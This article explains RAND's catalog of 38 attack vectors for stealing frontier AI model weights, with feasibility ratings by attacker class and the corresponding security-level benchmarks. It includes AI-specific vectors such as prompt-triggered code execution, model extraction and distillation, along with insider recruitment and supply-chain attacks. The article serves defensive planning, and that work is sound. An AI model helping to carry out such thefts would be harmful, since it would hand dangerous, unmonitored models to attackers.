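# RAND's catalog of attack vectors for stealing frontier AI model weights

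## What the report covers and how the catalog was compiled

In May 2024 the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, published *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). The report lists 38 "attack vectors" for stealing the weights of a frontier AI model, meaning a model that matches or exceeds the most capable of its time. An attack vector is one technique that brings an attacker closer to the weights, and a real theft usually combines several in sequence. The report groups the vectors into nine categories and rates how likely each of five classes of attacker is to succeed with each one.

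### What a thief gets

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. For a large language model, they fill a file measured in terabytes. Nearly all the cost of building the model goes into producing that file, through computing power, training data and accumulated engineering tricks, and someone who copies the file avoids that cost. Nevo and colleagues cite training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. They use an estimate that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They convert this to $0.0065 "per word", but the unit should be per thousand words.

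Besides the weights, a thief needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure of the model before training begins. The authors expect the architecture to be easier to steal than the weights because it is a small amount of information, many employees need to know it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights. In a podcast interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, the report's lead author said a thief would also need some machine-learning skill, but called all of these requirements "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights oneself. Once the model runs on the thief's machines, the developer can no longer monitor what anyone asks it, and a little further training removes the refusals the developer trained into it.

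A stolen model becomes outdated, but Nevo responded that how much this matters depends on what the thief wants. A country trying to keep up economically might still gain years. Someone who wants to do harm with a dangerous model has no reason to care that the developer has a better one a few months later.

Two capable models had leaked by the time the report came out: Meta's Llama in 2023 and Miqu, from the French company Mistral, in 2024. Nevo did not think security people could learn much from either leak. Meta was giving Llama to almost anyone who asked, and Mistral had shared Miqu quite freely with clients before an employee of one client posted it online. The report, by contrast, concerns companies that very much want to protect their weights.

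### What the authors left out

The report covers theft, copying and mimicry of the weights. Mimicry includes attacks that never touch the file, such as training a new model on the original's answers. The report does not cover the secrecy of training data, source code or architecture. It also excludes sabotage of a model and misuse of a legitimate interface, as when a paying customer gets a model to help with a crime. Poisoned training data is therefore not among the 38 vectors, and malicious prompts appear only where they cause a computer to run an attacker's code. A company could defend itself well against the whole catalog and still have other serious AI security problems.

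*Securing AI Model Weights* focuses on weights because they are valuable and practical to protect. A file that is terabytes in size is hard to move unnoticed, and most people who use a model don't need to read its weights, so a company can put them behind a restricted interface. The analysis assumes that the model is very large and that customers need to reach it online, which limits how far a company can isolate it. The researchers expect their findings to carry over to other frontier models with those two properties. The findings may not apply to a small model that runs on a disconnected machine.

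Nevo and colleagues also take no position on which models deserve this protection, though others in the field do. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, argued that it was already "too late" to worry about leaks because openly available models were catching up so quickly. The report describes what a developer or government would need to guard against if it decided that some weights needed protection.

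RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore, et al., 2026) fills part of the gap by applying the same framework to the techniques and design know-how behind AI models, including architecture. It keeps the nine categories and all 38 vectors, adapting some, and adds six new ones.

### Authors, money and the interim report

Five of the six authors worked at RAND: Sella Nevo, Ajay Karpur, Yogev Bar-On, Henry Alexander Bradley and Jeff Alstott. Nevo directed RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats and emerging technologies. The sixth, Dan Lahav, came from Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. The company's page about the report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, lists him as chief executive.

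The funding statement in RAND (2024) credits "gifts from RAND supporters" without naming the supporters. The 2026 follow-up refers readers to a public list of donors and states that donors have no influence over findings. One reviewer of the 2024 report came from RAND and one from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.

Nevo, Lahav, Karpur, Alstott and Jason Matheny published an interim report in October 2023. In the final version, Matheny appears in the acknowledgments instead of the author list, and Bar-On and Bradley join as authors. VentureBeat reported 40 vectors for the interim version. The final report lists 38, and its methodology chapter does not explain the difference. The difference probably matters little, because the count depends on where the authors chose to split one technique from the next, and their summary gives it as "approximately 38".

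### Five classes of attacker

The ratings depend on who is attacking, so the report sorts operations into five classes of "operational capacity", abbreviated OC1 through OC5.

| Class | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
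| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; the insider has access but far less money and skill |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, ability to intercept communications |
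| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The class titles are illustrations, and the definition governs where the two conflict. The classes describe operations, so the same organization can fall into more than one. A capable criminal group that launches a low-effort attack on many targets is running an OC2 operation. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year and reserve OC5 operations for a handful of priorities. Nevo compared OC4 and OC5 to a country's army and its special forces. In RAND's terms, a claim to be "secure against" a named country is therefore ambiguous without specifying how badly that country wants the weights.

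The budget covers the specific operation and excludes whatever the attacker already owns. Nevo and colleagues warn that a state reuses tools and footholds it paid for long ago, so one more attack costs it much less than building the capability from nothing. An intelligence agency can therefore do far more with ten million dollars than a newcomer can.

OC3 includes attackers as different as a disgruntled researcher and a ransomware gang, and the report acknowledges that this class is more diverse than the others. It groups them because defending against either takes a comparable level of investment, with measures that partly overlap. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the measures overlap because both attackers get past the first line of defense, so the defender needs further layers. The insider starts behind that line, and the gang gets through it by using zero-days, software flaws that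 neither the vendor nor the wider security community yet knows about.

Each OC3 score describes whichever member of the class is best at that technique, so a high score may reflect the insider, the gang or both, and the table does not mark which. Each class also includes the capacities of those below it. Taken literally, this gives every OC4 operation the access of a senior researcher, which is not unreasonable for an agency that can recruit one.

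### From interviews to a list

The work took more than a year, and interviews were a primary source for it. RAND gives the number of experts as 32:

- 8 senior information security staff from frontier AI companies
- 6 other senior staff from those companies
- 6 government national security personnel who specialize in information security
- 6 prominent information security experts from industry
- 4 independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier organizations
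- 2 specialists in insider threats

The report's conclusion gives the number of interviewees as 31 rather than 32, without explanation, but the difference doesn't affect the analysis. The interviewees' backgrounds matter more. Of the 32, 18 worked or had worked at organizations building frontier models and know how those organizations store and use weights. Going by these labels, far fewer had professional knowledge of what intelligence services can do, although Nevo said that the national security experts came from several countries and that the team had consulted people on the offensive as well as the defensive side.

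Alongside the interviews, the authors reviewed what Nevo estimates were several hundred academic papers, commercial security reports, government documents and press articles. They used these mostly to support individual statements and to see how others had organized similar material.

Candidate vectors came from both streams. For each one the authors looked for a case in which someone had used it successfully against a real digital system, and they admitted it to the list on any one of three grounds:

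- they found evidence of successful use in the real world;
- a majority of the experts who commented on it judged it to be nascent but likely, which is how several of the AI-specific vectors got in;
- several experts testified that real cases exist but that the evidence is not public, which applies to a few advanced techniques of nation-states.

RAND's researchers report that attackers have used the vast majority of the vectors in practice. Where they lacked direct evidence for a vector, they cited the closest analogous case.

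The first ground is solid, but it doesn't show that anyone has used a given vector to steal model weights. The search covered attacks on digital systems in general, so a vector can be included because it was used to steal emails or sabotage a factory. The other two grounds rely on the interviewees. "A majority of those who commented" could be a majority of a small group, and readers cannot check testimony about secret operations. Still, leaving out such techniques for lack of public evidence would have been worse in a document meant partly for people worried about attacks by states.

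Two lists from MITRE, an American nonprofit, influenced the catalog: ATT&CK, the standard list of attackers' tactics and techniques, and ATLAS, its counterpart for attacks on AI systems. RAND did not simply use ATT&CK because it is a general-purpose list, and RAND wanted one that concentrated on a single target and that policymakers could read without learning a new vocabulary. The catalog therefore focuses on the steps that directly advance an attacker toward the weights and gives less attention to the rest of what attackers do. Its 38 vectors do not line up with ATT&CK's headings, which makes the catalog harder to use for security teams that already organize their work by ATT&CK.

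### How the scores came about

Nevo and colleagues first asked experts to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. They then showed experts the tentative results and asked what looked wrong. Finally, they held in-person workshops where the experts could argue with one another. Some experts answered with ranges or in words, so the published figure is not an arithmetic mean. The researchers call it a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion.

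Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The authors asked them to give priority to estimates they thought were mistaken. That was a sensible use of the experts' time, but an expert who skipped a score may have agreed with it or may have known nothing about the technique. Seeing a provisional score may also have kept the experts' own estimates close to it. The authors don't publish the spread of estimates, so a reader who sees a 3 in the table can't tell whether the experts clustered there or split between 1 and 5.

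The report describes where experts disagreed. Their opinions varied little on the four categories of ordinary digital attack, such as exploiting software flaws and stealing passwords, but varied a great deal on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and unusual routes to data or networks. Most agreed that nobody really understands the AI-specific vectors. Experts also agreed much more about OC1 through OC3 than about OC4 and OC5.

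Of the 38 vectors, 15 are in the digital categories, 18 in the contested ones and five in the AI-specific one. The table has 190 scores, and only 45 of them, less than a quarter, pair a digital vector with an attacker in the lower three classes. These are the firmest scores in the table, and they cover attackers whom security teams already see every day. The count of 45 slightly overstates the agreement, since RAND singles out one of the 15 digital vectors, access to zero-days in bulk, as a subject of dispute.

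Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that defenders observe tens of thousands of OC1 and OC2 attacks a year and understand them well, while for the highest classes "there is huge uncertainty". Some experts had told the team that standard industry practice would stop even the best state operations, and others that no physically possible defense would. He thought the evidence clearly ruled out the first view. He considered the second somewhat overstated, because states are known to have wanted some secrets and failed to get them.

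*Securing AI Model Weights* presents its scores as rough. It discards an expert's claim that a technique is infeasible for some class of attacker if several known cases show otherwise. This filter is reasonable, but it probably works mostly in one direction, because documented break-ins can refute a claim that an attack is infeasible, while very little on the public record can refute a claim that it is easy. The report puts more emphasis on the opposite error, that a table built only from known cases would rate states too low. Most campaigns by advanced attackers run for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

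The 2026 follow-up kept all 38 vectors, but this is only weak evidence that the original selection was right. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues started from the 2024 list and asked about a different asset, and Nevo and Bradley co-wrote both reports. The follow-up was based on a new elicitation with 20 participants, which it describes in more detail than the 2024 report describes its own. The researchers collected ratings on worksheets before a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, interviewed eight experts individually and published a breakdown of the participants' fields.

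## The 38 attack vectors and their ratings

### How to read a score

Each score stands for a range of probabilities. A 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, a 2 means 20 to 40 percent, a 3 means 40 to 60 percent, a 4 means 60 to 80 percent, and a 5 means more than 80 percent. Anyone using the table needs the definition of this probability that Nevo and colleagues gave the experts.

The probability is for a single operation, so an attack rated 1 can still be a serious threat if many groups try it. For example, if ten groups independently try an attack that works 15 percent of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 80 percent.

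The experts assumed that the victim is an average technology company with only basic security, roughly at RAND's SL1 benchmark. It has commercial security products, updates its software fairly often and uses multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The odds of a successful attack should be lower at a better-defended company, but the table doesn't show how much lower. Some techniques exist only to defeat a particular defense, such as tamper-resistant hardware, and for those the experts assumed the victim has that defense.

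A step counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. Running code on a random company laptop with no useful permissions doesn't count. An attack can combine several steps, as in the breach of the password manager LastPass, one of the real cases in RAND's appendix. The attacker exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, installed a program that records keystrokes, and used the captured password to reach sensitive company material. This attack used at least two vectors, and neither vector's score would give the odds of the whole theft. Multiplying the scores wouldn't give those odds either, because the steps depend on one another and an attacker who fails at one can try a different route.

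Each score also reflects whether the weakness exists at the target, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker is willing to do so given the cost and risk. Unwillingness explains some of the lowest scores in the table.

In every class, not only OC3, a score describes the most capable actor. The experts worked from this longer definition, although a note under the table refers to "a single arbitrary actor", which sounds like a typical member. For states, most of the analysis assumes a foreign government acting in secret, so a company whose own government might use force or legal power against it is in a worse position than the scores reflect.

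### The full table

The table gives the scores that Nevo and colleagues published, with many of their vector names shortened or reworded. An asterisk marks a vector that they thought could change very rapidly.

| Category | Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Flaws with a patch the victim has not installed | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Reported flaws without a full patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
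| | Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Access to zero-days in bulk | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials | Social engineering of employees* | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| | Password guessing and cracking* | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| | Exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Expanding illegitimate access | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system | Encryption or authentication flaws | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
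| | Intentional backdoors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| | Code flaws in the access control system | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| | Secret material that undermines a protocol | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Bypassing the primary security system | Wrong configuration or unapplied policy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | Additional, less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| | Alternative, less secure ways to log in | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
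| AI-specific | Existing flaws in machine-learning software and hardware* | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| | Intentional compromise of the machine-learning supply chain* | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Code execution triggered by a prompt* | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| | Model extraction through queries* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | Model distillation from answers* | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Reaching air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
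| | Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | Wiretaps and eavesdropping | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Unauthorized physical access | Direct access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| | Planted portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| | Access to devices in other locations | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| | Evading physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| | Penetrating hardware security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
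| | Armed break-in at a facility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| | Military takeover of a facility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Supply chain | Services and equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Third-party code and infrastructure | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Vendors that hold the victim's information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| | Extortion of employees | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
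| | Candidate placement in sensitive jobs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| | Organizational leverage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| | Organizationally approved access | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The categories are mainly meant to make the list readable. Some group vectors by target, some by method, and some by the access an attacker needs. Because the categories overlap, their totals are not worth comparing. For example, the appendix cites the SolarWinds breach under three of them.

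### Software flaws, passwords and access controls

Running unauthorized code means making a device carry out an attacker's commands instead of its owner's. The four vectors differ in the kind of flaw the attacker exploits. One uses a flaw that has a patch the victim never installed, as in the LastPass case, where the patch was more than two years old. Another uses a flaw that is public but not fully fixed. A third uses a zero-day that the attacker found or bought, and the fourth draws on a large stock of zero-days.

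The lower three classes of attacker score higher on old flaws that already have a patch than on flaws that don't. This is probably because the old flaws are so common on neglected systems, and ready-made toolkits let people with very little expertise scan for them.

RAND says individual zero-days sold for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, which helps explain their scores. They score 2 for OC2 attackers, whose whole budget only reaches the bottom of that range, and 4 for OC3 groups, which can spend $1 million.

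A large stock of zero-days is a separate vector because extra layers of security and monitoring software can stop someone with two zero-days, but someone with 50 may be able to defeat them. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that China requires researchers and companies with any presence there to report flaws to the government, which passes them to its hackers. A capable attacker elsewhere could break into the channels researchers use to report flaws to vendors.

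Credentials are passwords, keys and similar proofs of identity. An attacker can trick someone into handing them over (social engineering), guess or crack them, find them exposed, or use initial access to collect more powerful ones. At Uber in 2022, an attacker tricked an employee, used persuasion to get past the authentication app, and then used the credentials to run code on more machines. RAND mentions a phishing service that can defeat multifactor authentication for $400 a month, which even an OC1 budget covers. Guessing passwords scores lower, at 2 for amateurs and only 4 for the strongest states, probably because the imagined victim's multifactor authentication blocks simple versions of the attack. Nevo and colleagues were particularly worried about emergency "break glass" access, which experts told them exists even in systems with many layers of defense. People with this access, who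 may work in legal or operations departments, can bypass those layers at once.

The third category covers attacks on the systems that control access. An attacker might break the encryption or authentication scheme, arrange for a deliberate weakness (a backdoor) in a product, exploit an ordinary bug in the access control software, or steal a secret on which the scheme relies. The 2011 attack on DigiNotar was of the last kind. DigiNotar issued the certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine, and whoever broke in produced false ones and exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians.

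No vector in this category scores a 5, even for OC5. Backdoors score only 2 at that level because few actors have enough influence over a widely used product or standard to plant one. These low scores can understate the threat because the table rates single operations, and a state that has broken a common encryption scheme can reuse the break thousands of times with little extra effort.

Bypassing the primary security system means finding a route that the security team forgot. The vectors are configuration mistakes, stray copies of the data, and neglected ways to log in, such as password recovery or an old interface that never got multifactor authentication. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street, and it contained patrol details, camera locations and plans for protecting the Queen. At an AI company, the stray copy could be a leftover training file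 or a copy of the weights that a researcher meant to be temporary. Stray copies score 5 for both classes of state operation. Configuration mistakes stay at 3 from OC3 upward, presumably because more money doesn't help an attacker if the company hasn't made the mistake.

### Attacks specific to AI systems

Three of the five AI-specific vectors let attackers run their own code. Attackers can exploit existing flaws in machine-learning software and hardware, plant new ones through the supply chain, or write a prompt that causes a model to execute their commands. In a supply-chain attack in December 2022, someone replaced a component of the prerelease version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning toolkit, with a malicious package that took sensitive data from the machines that installed it. RAND considers machine-learning infrastructure less secure than most software because the field changes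 quickly and the tools depend on a lot of unaudited code. Nevo said the documentation for some of these tools includes a warning against using them where security matters.

The other two vectors derive the model from its answers. In model extraction, the attacker works out the weights themselves from many queries. In distillation, the attacker trains a new model to imitate the answers, without needing the original weights. Extraction scores 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, though some experts thought it very easy and others thought it obviously infeasible. Researchers with ordinary customer access had already recovered the final layer of some OpenAI models. This layer turns the model's internal calculations into a score for each possible next token. A frontier model has far more weights than this layer contains, and nobody knew whether part of them would be useful to a thief.

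### Networks, buildings and suppliers

"Nontrivial access to data or networks" covers ways of getting information from places that look closed. One is to reach an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection. People still carry files in and out of such networks, usually on USB sticks. The security company ESET found 17 families of malware that used them over 15 years, all with suspected links to states. One of RAND's experts said that highly classified networks have about 300 unintended communications with the internet a year.

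Eavesdropping and wiretaps are the second vector, and side channels are the third. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of RSA, a common encryption method. A computer running RSA uses different amounts of electricity for multiplying two numbers and squaring one, so a record of its power use can reveal the secret key. In an older case, the CIA put microphones in an office below an Egyptian embassy to record the sounds of a cipher machine. Many experts doubted that anyone could leak terabytes of weights through a side channel, but a key that decrypts the weights is tiny. Side channels score 1 for OC3, even though the appendix cites researchers who used $3,000 of equipment to extract keys from outside a room. Opinions differed more on this vector than on most.

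Physical access has seven vectors:

- getting to a sensitive machine directly
- leaving an infected USB stick or cable for someone to plug in
- reaching a device at an employee's home, a hotel or an airport
- disabling or fooling digital locks, cameras and alarms
- defeating tamper-resistant hardware
- breaking in with armed agents
- taking over a facility by military force

Of these, only planted devices score above 1 for amateurs. The appendix's examples also include a London bank where attackers posing as overnight janitors installed keystroke recorders to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. The main example of military takeover is the 2021 coup in Myanmar, when soldiers broke into data centers across the country. Those soldiers belonged to the country's own army, so the coup is little evidence of whether a foreign state would seize a data center, the situation the table mostly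 assumes.

In a supply chain attack, the attacker compromises a service or piece of equipment the victim relies on, third-party code the victim builds into its own, or a vendor that holds the victim's data. The standard example is the SolarWinds breach, which began in 2019. Attackers linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service put a backdoor into the company's software updates, and 18,000 organizations installed it. The attackers then targeted more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, and had about 14 months of access before anyone caught them. The first two supply chain vectors each score 1, 2, 4, 5, 5. Vendors with access to information score lower throughout the upper classes, perhaps because the attacker has to find a vendor that holds something useful.

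### People

The five human intelligence vectors work by influencing people: bribes and cooperation, extortion, placing a trained agent as a job candidate, gaining leverage over the organization (through an investment, for example), and getting its leaders to approve access. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade, after recruiters won her over by appealing to her objections to American policy in Central America. RAND argues that outsiders overestimate how hard it is to recruit an insider. A recruiter can pretend to be anyone, and can tailor a story to an employee who wants slower AI progress or more openness.

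Nevo illustrated the insider risk with a calculation. If 50 employees can read the weights and each has a 98 percent chance of not stealing them, the chance that none does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent. The 98 percent figure is hypothetical, and the calculation treats the employees as independent, but it explains why insiders consistently worried the experts. The experts also saw an insider threat in many of the categories, including those about passwords, equipment and buildings.

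### How the scores change with the attacker

| Class | Vectors scoring above 1 | Vectors scoring 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | 0 |
| OC2 | 15 | 0 |
| OC3 | 29 | 2 |
| OC4 | 37 | 9 |
| OC5 | 38 | 20 |

The number of feasible vectors increases most between OC2 and OC3, where 14 more are rated above 1. Some of that increase reflects how RAND defined the classes, since OC3 is the first to include insiders. Among state attackers, the number of feasible vectors barely grows, but the odds of success improve. An OC5 operation has a better than 80 percent chance of succeeding with more than half the vectors, including every vector in the unauthorized code and human intelligence categories.

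The ratings rise for different reasons. Social engineering (3, 4, 5, 5, 5) needs little money or skill, so its ratings start high. Bribes (1, 1, 4, 4, 5) are out of reach for a lone hacker but not for a criminal group, and this vector also includes cooperation from employees who already hold a grudge. Candidate placement (1, 1, 1, 3, 5) requires training agents years in advance, which makes sense for a state that can send the same agent to any of several companies. Military takeover (1, 1, 1, 1, 2) has the lowest ratings. The appendix says it would not be too difficult for a state, but an armed attack would probably bring serious retaliation, which makes states less willing to try it.

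Nevo and colleagues say that eight vectors are likely infeasible for OC1 through OC3 but feasible for "OC4 or OC5". The table gives nine:

- intentional backdoors
- model extraction
- side channels
- evading physical access controls
- penetrating hardware security
- armed break-in
- military takeover
- candidate placement
- organizational leverage

The count is eight if a vector has to be feasible for both OC4 and OC5, which excludes military takeover. The report's conclusion says "OC4 and OC5", so the authors probably counted this way. Their summary says "about a dozen" vectors are infeasible for nonstate actors, which doesn't match any cutoff in the table. Nine vectors score 1 for OC3, and 19 score 2 or less.

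"Infeasible" is also too strong for some of the nine. The appendix's examples of evading physical access controls all involve security researchers, activists or hotel burglars, not states. Its example of an armed break-in is a robbery at a Chicago data center, where thieves incapacitated a guard and took servers. None of these people were after model weights, so the cases don't refute the scores. Still, a company that expects only criminals shouldn't ignore these vectors entirely.

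### Vectors that could change quickly

All the scores describe feasibility in 2024. The seven with an asterisk are social engineering, password guessing and cracking, and the five AI-specific vectors. RAND doesn't explain why it marked each one or predict whether its scores will rise or fall, although its appendix notes that language models were already automating targeted phishing, and that attacks on AI systems were too new to have much of a record. Other scores may have changed too. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, an AI coding agent solved each of a set of hacking challenges in under an hour with little guidance, so the scores for amateurs may now be too low.

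## From the ratings to a list of defenses

A company first chooses the class of attacker it wants to withstand. It then finds every vector that scores above 1 for that class and lists the measures that counter each one. A company worried about criminal groups and insiders (OC3) has 29 vectors to counter, and one worried about standard state operations (OC4) has 37.

RAND did much of this work in advance. It defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each as the protection a system needs to stop the attacker class of the same number. For each level, it wrote a benchmark, a sample list of minimum measures. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 has also taken the measures for SL1 through SL3.

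| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what the benchmark adds | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Commercial security products, multifactor authentication, access logs | None specified |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunists | Weights on servers only, hardware security keys, outside penetration tests | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying difficult, background checks, query limits | 2 |
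| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Separate storage for weights, hardware limits on output, a security team of about 100 | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top institutions | A completely isolated network, strict limits on suppliers, protection for executives | 8 |

An independent layer is one that the security team believes would hold even if all the others failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, they count the whole system as having failed. The higher security levels are defined more cautiously. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations.

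### How a defense gets its level

RAND's rule is that a defense against a vector belongs to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector.

Distillation scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 and 2 for OC3, so the defenses start at SL3. The SL3 benchmark limits how many queries per second one account can make and calls for monitoring to detect distillation attempts, including those spread over many accounts. RAND justifies the query limit by noting that extracting all the weights would likely take months even at 100 tokens per second. This is less reassuring for distillation, which doesn't require copying the weights. One account running at that speed would collect about 260 million tokens of training material a month, so the monitoring probably matters more than the query limit.

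Organizational leverage, such as pressure from an investor, scores 1 for OC1 through OC3 and 3 for OC4. The defense therefore appears at SL4, where the company thoroughly vets its investors and anyone else with similar influence.

Side channels also first score above 1 at OC4. At SL4, the machines that hold the weights must not share a room with untrusted devices, be visible through a window or stand near a thin wall bordering an untrusted space. SL5 adds stronger measures, such as deliberate noise and a constant response time, so that attackers can't learn anything about a model's calculations from how long it takes to answer.

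The rule doesn't fully explain the benchmarks. It adds 10 vectors at SL1, five at SL2, 14 at SL3, eight at SL4 and only one at SL5, which is military takeover. Yet the SL5 benchmark adds 17 measures, most of which strengthen defenses against attacks already feasible for OC4. Stray copies of the weights are another exception. They score 2 even for amateurs, but the first measure aimed specifically at them, monitoring copies across the company's network, doesn't appear until SL2.

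These departures come from expert judgment. RAND revised the benchmarks over several rounds of consultation to account for how measures interact and how much backup a system needs if one of them fails. It says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and a company may reach the same goal in a different way. Someone drawing up a list of defenses should therefore use the score table to check for gaps and the benchmarks to judge how strong each defense needs to be.

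In 2024, RAND said that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", partly because of missing equipment. The researchers wanted a tamper-resistant device that could hold the weights and answer queries but had no way to output the weights. They expected a company would also need help from the national security community. For the lower levels, they advised companies to finish one level properly before investing in the next, but to start early on measures that take years.

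### Mistakes to avoid

The rule leaves out vectors that score 1, but each score is for a single operation, and the chance of success grows with repeated attempts. Ten independent attempts at 10 percent each give a 65 percent chance of at least one success. For a vector rated 2, five attempts give 67 to 92 percent. These figures are probably too high, because real attempts aren't fully independent and one good defense may stop them all. A company that attracts many attackers should still look at the vectors just below the cutoff.

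Strength against one category of attack also doesn't make up for a gap in another. By RAND's scores, an OC4 operation would still have 33 feasible vectors even if a company closed off all four for running unauthorized code, and stray copies alone would give the operation a better than 80 percent chance of getting closer to the weights.

Those scores describe an attack on an SL1 company, so they can't measure the remaining risk at a company with stronger defenses. For example, social engineering scores 5 for OC3 against ordinary multifactor authentication. A company at SL2 uses hardware security keys, which resist phishing, so the 5 probably overstates the danger there. A company has to test its defenses to find out how well they work, and the benchmarks require outside penetration tests from SL2 upward.

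### What the experts disagreed about

The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, differed over details for SL3, and disagreed about what would work at all for SL4 and SL5.

One dispute was about how many people should have access to the weights. Some experts insisted that the weights can't be secure unless a company cuts this number drastically, perhaps to the low tens. If there is a 98 percent chance that any one employee won't steal the weights, a hypothetical figure from Nevo, the chance that nobody steals them is 67 percent with 20 employees and 13 percent with 100. Other experts thought such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally gives researchers full access to the weights, so a strict limit would interfere with that research.

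RAND's compromise is to restrict both how many people can use the weights and what they can do with them. At SL3, up to 100 people can run their own code on the weights if output is limited, 50 can work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 can make copies.

The experts also argued about whether limiting how much data can leave a system works. A limit should slow the theft of a file as large as the model weights. Supporters considered it extremely useful and thought it need not interfere with legitimate work. Opponents thought it would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

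RAND's example figures partly support both sides. A researcher with the suggested SL3 quota of 1 gigabyte a month would need more than 80 years to copy a one-terabyte model. But the example allows 50 such accounts, and an attacker who controlled all of them could finish in 20 months. RAND also advises assuming that a thief could need only a tenth of the file or less, since a compressed version or part of a model may work well enough. Copying a tenth would take the 50 accounts two months.

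At SL4, the cap applies to everything that leaves the protected system, including answers to customers. RAND suggests limiting yearly output to about 5 percent of the size of the weights, though it says the right figure needs more research. For a one-terabyte model, this is about 1.6 kilobytes per second. A popular chatbot produces far more text than that, so its developer would have to run many protected copies or loosen the cap, and either would make theft easier.

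Experts disagreed most about the most capable states. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough against every attacker, which would make SL4 and SL5 a waste of money, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, which would make SL5 futile. Nevo rejected the first view and doubted the second. RAND lists severe breaches at organizations that had invested heavily in security, including US intelligence agencies. SL4 and SL5 are best treated as informed guesses about what would be enough.

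There was overwhelming agreement that good basic security infrastructure and confidential computing are valuable. In confidential computing, a processor decrypts the weights only inside a sealed part of its hardware. In 2024, it wasn't ready for routine use on AI chips, and existing versions didn't protect against physical attacks.

### Re-rating the vectors for 2026

In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published expert judgments on the theft of algorithmic insights rather than weights. Their experts considered several vectors feasible even for OC1, including exposed credentials, social engineering and attacks through the software supply chain. In 2024, attacks through third-party code scored only 1 for that class. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the assets differ and the newer study converted yes-or-no answers to a five-point scale. Still, they suggest that companies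 shouldn't assume supply chain attacks are too difficult for amateurs.

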